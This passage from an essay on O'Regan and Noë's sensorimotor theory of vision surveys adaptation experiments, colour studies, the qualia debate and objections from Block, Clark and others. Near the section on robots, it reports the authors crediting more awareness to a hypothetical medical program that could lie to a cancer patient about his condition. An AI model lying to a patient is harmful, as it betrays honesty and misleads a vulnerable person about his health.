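The intermediate stages of adaptation interest O'Regan and Noë most, because different abilities recovered separately. Ivo Kohler's observers saw a candle as upside down until someone lit it, then saw it as upright, since flames go up. After 18 days in reversing goggles, one of them, Grill, saw traffic driving on the correct side of the road but still saw the number plates in mirror writing. James Taylor's subject, the mathematician Seymour Papert, wore left-right reversing goggles for part of each day and practised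 by walking round a chair while touching it. On the eighth day he saw the chair simultaneously on the side where it touched him and on the opposite side. Taylor found that adaptation was specific to the limbs and activities a subject had trained, such as standing on one foot or riding a bicycle.

If the brain adapted by turning a single inner picture the right way round, the car and its number plate should have turned together. O'Regan and Noë conclude that seeing is made up of many skills, and that reading and reaching can adapt at different rates. Justin Broackes, whose commentary is friendly on this point, concludes more cautiously that the brain's representations are more scattered than people had thought, and the number-plate evidence is consistent with both conclusions.

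It is harder to tell whether the world ever comes to *look* upright. For *The myth of upright vision* (1999), David Linden and colleagues had four people wear inverting goggles for six to ten days. The subjects quickly learned to act correctly, but none of them said upright vision had returned. Their perception of shape from shading, which depends on where the light seems to come from, still followed the inverted image, and brain scans showed no change in the maps of the early visual areas. O'Regan and Noë cite this study only in a note, where they also warn readers to be careful with the words "upside down".

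It deserved more attention than that, because people who can reach and walk correctly have learned a good deal about how movement now affects their input. If the scene still looks inverted to them, their skill has adapted without a matching change in appearance. O'Regan and Noë could reply that six to ten days is shorter than Grill's 18, and that these subjects had not yet mastered everything, including shading. This may be right, but the theory then needs a way to measure mastery without asking people how things look. Otherwise any failure of appearance to adapt can count as incomplete mastery.

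Experimenters can also interfere with the laws by stopping the eyes from exploring. Tatjana Nazir and O'Regan asked people to learn to tell apart three unfamiliar symbols that resembled Chinese characters. A computer tracked their eyes and removed the symbol as soon as they looked away from its centre. People found this extremely irritating and needed hundreds of trials to learn the symbols. Even then, they often failed to recognise a symbol that appeared half a degree from where they had learned it.

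So eye movements help people to learn shapes, but people can also learn shapes without them, although what they learn is then closely tied to one place on the retina. Other experiments show that people can pick out a target picture from a series that changes every 125 milliseconds, which is too fast for an eye movement. O'Regan and Noë suggest that viewers do this using a few familiar features and are probably not seeing the pictures "in the normal sense of the word". This looks like special pleading, particularly as they accept in their reply to critics that a person can see without moving if she has the right knowledge.

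### Red

The theory must also explain differences within a single sense. O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005), in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, start with the example of a sponge, and say that to feel its softness is to know, in a practical way, that it will yield if pressed. They argue that one cannot imagine pressing the sponge, feeling it yield in this way, and experiencing it as hard, whereas one can always imagine a given brain process occurring with a different feeling.

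Softness is a favourable example because people explore it by squeezing, whereas colour seems to involve no comparable action. O'Regan and Noë reply that the eye samples colour unevenly, so eye movements over a coloured patch cause characteristic changes. A yellowish pigment over the centre of the retina absorbs up to half of the short-wavelength light. The cones, the receptors that distinguish colours, therefore receive proportionately less of that light when someone looks straight at a red patch than when she looks to one side. They also become sparse away from the centre. Further changes occur when the patch tilts or moves from yellowish sunlight into the bluer light of the sky. According to the theory, seeing red is having practical knowledge of this whole set of changes.

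Broackes had earlier proposed that a surface's colour *is* the way the surface changes the light as it moves. People who lack one type of cone struggle to tell red from green in the laboratory but often manage well in daily life, apparently because they can use such changes. Broackes, who has a colour deficiency himself, says that red and green look different to him, although in some lighting he mistakes dark red things for dark green ones. O'Regan and Noë go further by holding that the experience of colour consists in using one's knowledge of the laws governing these changes.

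O'Regan and Noë derive a surprising prediction from their account. Suppose a computer tracks a viewer's eyes and makes a patch red whenever she looks at it and green whenever she looks away. With enough training, she should come to feel that a green patch at the edge of vision and a red one at the centre have the same colour. Kohler had done something similar with spectacles tinted blue on one side and yellow on the other. His observers apparently came to see colours normally, but he described their reports only informally.

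Aline Bompas and O'Regan ran a controlled version, which they published in 2006 as *More evidence for sensorimotor adaptation in color perception*. Viewers moved their eyes between a red patch on the left of a screen and a green patch on the right, so each leftward or rightward eye movement went with a particular change of colour. After 40 minutes, the experimenters showed yellow patches on both sides. For the two to look alike, the left one now had to be slightly redder and the right one slightly greener. The viewers had begun to discount the colour change that went with the movement. The effect did not appear when they kept their eyes still during training, so it did not come from tired receptors in one part of the retina.

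The shift went in the predicted direction but was far too small to make red and green look the same. A later experiment comes closer to the original design, though it used the fineness of a pattern instead of its colour. In *Predicting object features across saccades* (2014), Arvid Herwig and Werner Schneider secretly changed an object's pattern while viewers' eyes were moving towards it. Afterwards, viewers' judgments of such an object at the edge of vision leaned towards what they had previously seen when they looked straight at it.

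Both experiments support the claim that the visual system learns how eye movements change its input and that this learning affects how things look. A defender of internal representations can accept this and say that the brain uses what it has learned to adjust its code for colour. An experiment would favour the stronger claim, that the laws *make up* the colour, only if someone saw red when she was given the laws for red while her cones received light that normally looks green. Forty minutes in a laboratory is far too short to test this.

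### How exact must the laws be?

The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio question whether every small change in these laws would change experience. They imagine a creature whose eyes jump slightly faster than ours. Some of its apparatus-related contingencies differ from ours, but it is hard to believe that the world must therefore look different to it. They accuse O'Regan and Noë of "sensorimotor chauvinism", the view that only a creature with a body exactly like ours could have experiences like ours. They suggest instead that planning and reasoning filter these laws, so that only some of them, at some level of detail, affect conscious experience.

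O'Regan and Noë agree that the answer depends on how finely the laws are described. At a coarse level, the vibrators on the back obey some of the laws of vision, so using them counts as a kind of seeing. At a fine level, they accept the criticism that bodily differences bring differences in experience, and that only a body like ours could produce exactly our relations between movement and input. Elsewhere in the reply, they suggest that the finest laws determine what red is like for a particular person, while broader laws, such as those describing how surfaces reflect light when they tilt, are common to nearly everyone.

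This is consistent, but it implies that no two people see quite the same red, since no two people have exactly the same eyes, and it is hard to see how anyone could check. Kohler's tinted spectacles also raise a difficulty. If his observers did come to see colours as they had before, a large change in the laws left their experience much as it was. O'Regan and Noë could say that the broader laws had stayed the same, but they give no rule for deciding in advance which level of law matters. Clark and Toribio's filter would supply one, at least in outline, and it fits O'Regan and Noë's theory, which already requires the perceiver to use her mastery of the laws in thought and action.

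### Blackmore's three experiments

In *Three experiments to test the sensorimotor theory of vision*, Blackmore (2001) derived predictions from the boldest version of the theory. In her first proposed experiment, people would wear goggles that scramble the image completely. At first they would see only noise. But if the brain works from the laws of change and not from a picture, she argued, a scrambled image should be no harder to learn than an inverted one, and ordinary sight should gradually return.

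O'Regan and Noë had already tried this with a colleague, Christopher Tyler, "at present without success". They still found it promising, because people with a new blind patch on the retina soon stop noticing it. They also predicted that people who see straight lines as wiggly because disease has buckled their retinas should come to see the lines as straight if the buckling stays constant. One unsuccessful attempt doesn't refute the theory, since nobody knows how much practice would be enough. But Blackmore's claim about difficulty goes beyond what the theory requires. Scrambling an image, unlike inverting it, separates neighbouring points, so a brain that detects edges by comparing neighbours would have far more to relearn.

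Blackmore's second experiment concerns the "facial vision" of blind people, who often sense a large object less than a metre away as a light touch on the face, like a veil or cobweb. They are actually hearing faint echoes from the object. William James found that the sense depended on hearing when he stopped blind people's ears with putty, and Kohler found that it persisted when he anaesthetised their faces. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the echoes change with small head movements much as the touch of a veil would. The match can't be exact, because the same people told Kohler that real veils felt quite different. Blackmore points out that the ears normally move with the face. If people explored virtual objects with virtual ears steered by hand, the theory implies that they would feel the objects on their hands. O'Regan and Noë were starting similar experiments when they wrote their reply,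 and hoped they would work because people can come to feel a rubber arm as their own when an experimenter strokes it in time with their real, hidden one.

In the third and most direct experiment, one person explores a scene freely with her eyes, while a second receives exactly the same changing input but cannot affect it by moving his eyes. Blackmore thinks the theory makes a "strong prediction" that the first person will see and the second will be blind.

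O'Regan and Noë compare this with Richard Held and Alan Hein's study of kittens in a carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other along, so both received similar visual stimulation, but only the active kitten went on to guide its movements normally by sight. The study is strong evidence that self-produced movement matters for learning to use vision, but weaker evidence that the passive kitten was blind. That kitten could still move its eyes, with the usual effects on its visual input, and clumsy behaviour does not prove that an animal sees nothing.

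It is also unclear whether the theory predicts blindness in an adult. O'Regan and Noë allow that a paralysed person can see if she once had control over her visual input, and Blackmore's second viewer would have had a lifetime of such control. But they suggest that the brain continually updates its knowledge of the laws, so losing control might affect vision sooner than most theories predict. They could not say how soon, and had not run the experiment because they lacked willing subjects.

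## Does the theory explain conscious experience?

If someone ran Blackmore's last experiment and the second viewer did go blind, that would show that sight depends on control over what reaches the eyes, but not why exploring a scene feels like anything to the first viewer. Many philosophers use "qualia" for the supposed intrinsic properties of experience, such as the redness of seeing red. They think an explanatory gap separates qualia from anything physical, because no amount of knowledge about the brain and body seems to explain why there is any feeling at all. O'Regan and Noë think there is no gap, because there are no qualia.

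### Driving a Porsche

O'Regan and Noë argue that qualia, if they existed, would be properties of inner states or events, but that experiences are things people do, not inner states. They conclude that no inner state has qualia and that neuroscientists need not look for a process that produces them. In their view, believers in qualia make what Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, like the visitor in Ryle's book who has seen the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the university is.

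Justin Broackes doubts that O'Regan and Noë can dismiss qualia by arguing that experience is something people do and not a state they are in. Swimming ten miles in the rain is something a person does, he points out, but the experience of it is something she gets while swimming. Activity can also put people into states, such as embarrassment, and someone who looks for minutes at a large single-coloured painting may be in one perceptual state throughout. A believer in qualia could then ask what properties that state has.

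O'Regan and Noë rely on the example of driving a Porsche to make their claim plausible. They say the distinctive feel of driving one consists in how the car accelerates when the driver presses the pedal, how it takes corners and how smoothly the gears change, together with her confident knowledge of how it will respond. The feel isn't a flutter that comes over her. Someone driving a Porsche for the first time lacks some of this knowledge, so it feels different to her than to a connoisseur. To explain the feel, a scientist would have to explain how the brain supports each of the driver's skills, but would not have to find a further process that generates the feel.

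O'Regan and Noë also apply their account to a person whose view is filled by a red wall. They say that when she tries to describe the experience, she attends to the wall's hue, then perhaps to its brightness, and each time draws on her practical knowledge of red surfaces. In their view, the experience has "no simple, unanalyzable core".

The red wall is an awkward example for the theory because, as the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey points out, when everything in view is red, moving the eyes changes nothing, yet the person still sees red. A uniformly green view would be just as unchanging, so the lack of change can't be what makes the wall look red. O'Regan and Noë could appeal to what would happen if the light changed or an edge came into view. Humphrey also doubts that the theory extends to the taste of salt or a pain in the stomach, where there is little to explore.

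The Porsche example is persuasive partly because the driver already feels its ingredients, such as the car surging and leaning. The psychologist Klaus Oberauer asks whether a perceiver whose eyes move over something red experiences the resulting changes in input. If she does, the problem has only moved from explaining her experience of red to explaining her experience of those changes. If she doesn't, O'Regan and Noë have to explain how ingredients without any feeling add up to an experience, which they can't do just by showing that the experience is complex.

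### Why people believe in qualia

If qualia are an illusion, there must be some reason people believe in them, and O'Regan and Noë suggest two. People overlook how many different things they do when they see, so a varied activity seems to them like a single sensation. They also mistake constant access to something for its constant presence in the mind, as they do with the detail in a scene. Someone finds the redness of a wall whenever she looks for it, so a feeling of redness seems to have been in her head all along.

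Jonathan Cohen argues that if these errors caused the illusion, correcting them should remove it. But a person could learn all about eye movements and the uneven spread of cones, and accept that she does not continuously represent the whole scene, and still believe that seeing it has a certain quality. Cohen also finds it strange that O'Regan and Noë explain why ordinary people have the illusion and then deny that most of them do. On their account, a gallery visitor describing what it is like to look at a painting will talk about what it reminds her of or whether she likes it, not about intrinsic properties of her visual state.

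Cohen's check works against the claim that experience has no quality, but O'Regan and Noë don't make that claim. They want people to give up the further belief that the quality belongs to something inside the head, and someone who accepted their diagnosis might well do so. But explaining how people could come to hold a belief by mistake doesn't show that the belief is false.

O'Regan and Noë are more convincing about why people find experiences so hard to put into words. People also struggle to describe everything they do when they play an instrument or speak a language, and nobody concludes that these skills involve mysterious inner objects. If seeing is a skill too, it should be just as hard to describe.

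### Qualities without qualia

O'Regan and Noë accept that there is something it is like to see, but they hold that the qualitative character of experience belongs to a person's activity in the world and not to a state of her brain.

This is their main difference from Daniel Dennett. They agree with him that there is no place in the brain where information arrives and becomes conscious, and that people can be wrong about their own experience. Dennett's method, which he calls heterophenomenology, treats a person's reports about her experience as evidence with no special authority. O'Regan and Noë are more hopeful about the first-person view. They think people can study experience by attending carefully to how they explore things, and that Dennett misdescribes how the world seems to perceivers because he pays too little attention to this. (His reply about people's surprise applies here too.)

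Susan Blackmore saw some confusion in this position. O'Regan and Noë call qualia an illusion and reject "phenomenal consciousness", yet they criticise Dennett for neglecting the actual phenomenology, when Dennett had written that there is no such thing. Martin Kurthen, an epilepsy researcher in Bonn, argued that they have only two options. If they accept that experience has felt qualities, one can still ask why skilled activity should have them, so the explanatory gap remains. If they deny it, they are eliminativists, who hold that there is nothing there to explain.

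O'Regan and Noë anticipate the objection. They answer that their critics expect skill to produce experience, a feat that brain activity failed to perform, when "there is no feat to be accomplished". They return to MacKay's bottle and say that feeling that the whole bottle is there just *is* knowing that moving your hand would bring it into contact with more of the bottle.

This is convincing about the bottle's presence, because the feeling that something is there to be touched is already close to an expectation about touching. It is less convincing about the coldness of the glass. If O'Regan and Noë may say that experience simply is skilled activity, a neuroscientist may equally say that it simply is a pattern of synchronised firing, and refuse to explain why. O'Regan and Noë object to exactly that kind of theory at the start of their article. As Kurthen says, they need an independent argument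 for identifying experience with skilled activity. Their best one is the later argument about the softness of a sponge, but it concerns which feeling goes with which activity, and assumes that the person squeezing the sponge feels something.

The bluntest complaint that the theory doesn't explain conscious experience comes from the journal's own editorial commentary, printed before the others. It is unsigned, but Stevan Harnad, the journal's founding editor, probably wrote it, since the only works it cites are his. According to the commentary, seeing is feeling. A device can take in light and respond to it, but a conscious system also feels something when it does so, and a theory of action has to explain why. On this view, calling qualia an illusion doesn't help, because qualia are feelings, and nobody can be under the illusion of feeling something when they feel nothing.

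O'Regan and Noë can fairly say that they never denied that people have feelings. But they still need to answer the request for an explanation, and they are inconsistent about whether they offer one. In their summary of the argument about qualia, they write that they "do not claim" that sensorimotor contingencies can explain the physical basis of conscious experience. In their conclusion, they say that mastery of these contingencies and its use in thought and action "are sufficient to explain the otherwise elusive character of visual consciousness". Their arguments support the first statement much better than the second.

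### A laptop and a table-tennis robot

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two things people may mean by consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a person can use it in reasoning, speech and action, and a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. He imagines a patient with "superblindsight" to show that the first kind of consciousness could occur without the second. Brain damage has left her blind in part of her visual field, but she has learned to trust her guesses about that part enough to use the information freely, although she says she experiences nothing there.

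O'Regan and Noë doubt that the case makes sense. Real patients of this kind pick up very little, such as the tilt of a pattern of lines. It would be very odd to say that someone did not see a painting if she could describe all its colours and shapes, lost them when the lights went out, and noticed at once when anything changed. O'Regan and Noë also reject Block's example of a person deep in conversation who suddenly notices that a drill has been running outside. Block says she was hearing the drill all along. O'Regan and Noë say her auditory system registered it, but she did not hear it because she had no access to the sound at the time.

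In his commentary, Block calls O'Regan and Noë's theory a form of behaviourism, the doctrine that having a mind consists in how one's behaviour depends on one's input. He imagines someone who can distinguish only a few shades of light and dark, roughly as if half a ping-pong ball covered each eye, and who is paralysed and can do little except blink. So few relations between movement and visual input remain that someone could program them into an ordinary laptop. If those relations make up experience, the laptop has experiences like hers, but surely she has some visual experience and the laptop has none.

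Block argues more broadly that different inner processes can produce the same relations between input and output. Two computers can give identical answers to sums, one by calculating in decimal and the other by converting to binary and back. Similarly, he thinks, the relations that experience supports in a person could come from simple calculations in a machine that has no experience.

The laptop is not a counterexample to the theory, because O'Regan and Noë require not only sensorimotor contingencies but also mastery of them and the use of that mastery in thought and planning. The paralysed woman can wonder whether it is getting dark and decide to ask for a lamp, while the laptop can do neither. O'Regan and Noë also appealed to what the brain does with contingencies when they rejected the charge of behaviourism in their reply. This response answers the example as Block gives it, but it concedes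 part of his case, because the woman now differs from the laptop largely in what happens between input and output, which is where Block located experience.

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio describe a machine that has more of what the theory requires. A good table-tennis robot uses visual input, learns how its own movements change that input, and applies what it has learned to simple goals, such as winning but not by too many points. Such robots existed, and Clark and Toribio thought they met every condition in the article. Yet Clark and Toribio found it implausible that these robots had even modest visual experience. Oberauer imagined a robot that could drive a Porsche, and preferred to stay agnostic about its inner life "even for a very graceful robot".

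O'Regan and Noë measure a machine's awareness by its planning and rational behaviour. They thought the machines of 2001 had little awareness because those machines planned poorly and dealt with little variety in their surroundings. They say they would credit a system with more awareness if it were, for example, a chess program that spares a child's feelings or a medical program that could lie to a cancer patient about his condition.

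By this standard the table-tennis robot is slightly aware. Whether it also feels anything depends on whether awareness, in O'Regan and Noë's sense, includes feeling. They say elsewhere that once both kinds of contingency are in place, awareness accounts for "just about all the rest" of what seeing is like, which suggests that the robot does have a faint experience. This view is consistent, and the strong impression that a robot feels nothing doesn't prove that it feels nothing. But their only reason for thinking the robot feels anything is the definition that Clark and Toribio were questioning.

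### Dreams, hallucinations and paralysis

Other critics argue that experience can occur without exploration. O'Brien and Opie (2001), in *Sins of omission and commission*, defend the view that the brain constructs visual experience. They point out that people have visual experiences when they dream or hallucinate, even though their eyes are not interacting with the things they seem to see.

O'Regan and Noë treat dreams mainly as a supposed argument for pictures in the brain. They answer that a dream can seem like a picture without any inner picture, just as a computer can put letters on a screen without having letters in its circuits. O'Brien and Opie call this response "lame" because it addresses the wrong problem. They object that the activity that is supposed to make up experience is missing during a dream, whatever form the brain's representations take.

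The philosopher Antti Revonsuo makes the same point with evidence from sleep research. Dreamers usually feel that they have a body in the middle of a world, much as they do when awake, rather than that they are watching pictures. Yet in REM sleep, the stage he discusses, the brain largely blocks signals from the senses, and the muscles are almost completely paralysed. People who have gone blind sometimes still dream in full colour and see the faces of people they love. Revonsuo concludes that the brain alone is enough for the whole range of conscious experience. Ernst Niebur adds that surgeons can cause vivid perceptions by electrically stimulating a patient's exposed cortex, even though the patient has little or no mastery over what she perceives.

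In their reply, O'Regan and Noë conceded Revonsuo's point about dreams but noted that dreams are unstable. If a dreamer's experience differs from waking sight because there is no world to hold it steady, then Revonsuo can't generalize directly from dreams to all experience. But a blind man who dreams of his wife's face has a visual experience, and its visual character must come from knowledge now in his brain, however he acquired it. A critic will ask why the same knowledge could not also be enough when he is awake. O'Regan and Noë would have to show that current contact with the world adds something to the *feel* of seeing, beyond making it steadier and more accurate.

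Paralysis is a less serious problem for the theory. The neuroscientists Geraint Rees and Chris Frith cite Jean-Dominique Bauby, who seemed to have normal consciousness and wrote a best-selling book although he could move little except an eyelid. O'Regan and Noë account for such cases by appealing to what a paralysed person still knows. But Rees and Frith anticipated this reply and pointed out that if mastery can be entirely covert, O'Regan and Noë have to say how it differs from familiar brain functions such as attention and working memory. Brain areas associated with attention and the control of movement are more active when people become aware of something, even if neither the stimulus nor their behaviour changes.

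### Why sights have a feel and thoughts do not

Practical knowledge alone cannot explain conscious experience, because people often use it without any sensory feel, for instance when they do mental arithmetic. In their 2005 paper, O'Regan and colleagues try to explain why seeing red or being in pain has a sensory feel, while thinking about red or remembering a pain does not. They attribute the difference to two measurable features of the interaction between a perceiver and the world.

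Corporality is the extent to which activity in a nerve channel depends systematically on movements of the body. Signals from the eye have high corporality because almost any movement changes them, whereas thoughts and memories have none. Alerting capacity is the extent to which a change in the input captures attention and interrupts the person's thoughts, as a sudden noise does. The two are complementary, since corporality concerns how action affects input and alerting capacity concerns how input affects the control of behaviour.

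The theory would explain why things can seem more or less present by how their images change when the viewer moves and whether changes in them attract her attention. The image of an object in full view changes whenever she moves, and she notices if the object itself changes. Neither is true of an object in another room, so she may know it is there but does not sense it. A partly hidden object falls in between, because a slight movement would reveal more of it.

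O'Regan and colleagues plot mental phenomena on a chart with these two features as its axes. Sight, hearing, touch and smell score high on both. Pain seizes attention exceptionally well but has somewhat less corporality, especially in the case of a headache, which moving the body hardly changes. They suggest that this may be why headaches feel internal and hard to locate. The sense of where one's limbs are depends closely on movement but rarely seizes attention, so, they say, people know the position of their limbs without having a sensation of it. They tentatively place the feeling of being rich near the bottom, since a rich person can do certain things with her money but gets no warning signal when her account is empty.

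The chart improves on the 2001 article because it makes claims that could turn out to be false. Some cases already look difficult for it. Ringing in the ears usually stays much the same however a person turns her head, and after some years it may seldom interrupt her, but when she attends to it she still hears a sound. Dreams are also difficult, because the sleeper's real movements do not control what she sees. To explain them, the theory would have to count the changes a dreamer expects from moving rather than those that occur.

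The chart does not close the gap by itself either. If every state with a sensory feel scored high on both features and every other state scored low, the correlation would be perfect, but O'Regan and Noë had used their example of a projection room in the monkey's brain to argue that a perfect correlation explains nothing. O'Regan and colleagues call their two concepts "possible first steps toward explanations". They also say that the chart measures how sensory a state is, not whether it is conscious, since thoughts can be conscious too. So the chart may help explain why a pain differs from the thought of a pain, but it does not explain why either is conscious.

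### Where the authors parted

After this the two men developed the theory in different directions. Noë had already made perceptual presence his main subject in *Action in Perception* (2004), where he asks how the far side of a tomato can seem present when it is out of view. He answers that the perceiver can access it by moving. He also argues that the physical basis of some experiences may extend beyond the brain to the body and its surroundings. Block objected in a 2005 review that Noë had confused what causes an experience with what constitutes it. Moving around a tomato may well affect how it looks, but so does switching on a lamp, and that doesn't make the switch part of the experience. Noë's later emphasis on habit and the whole animal takes him further from any attempt to explain experience as a combination of simpler functions.

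O'Regan kept to the 2005 programme. His *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell* (2011) retains the two earlier features and adds two more, that sensations are rich in detail and that the world is partly outside the perceiver's control. He holds that a person consciously feels something when she is engaged in an interaction of this kind and has access to the fact that she is. He accepts that a robot could in principle meet these conditions and would then feel. He defended his account in a published exchange with Block in 2012. Noë can answer Block's laptop example by saying that a laptop is not an animal with habits and a world of its own. O'Regan has to say that the laptop does too little to have experiences, and that a machine that did enough would have them.
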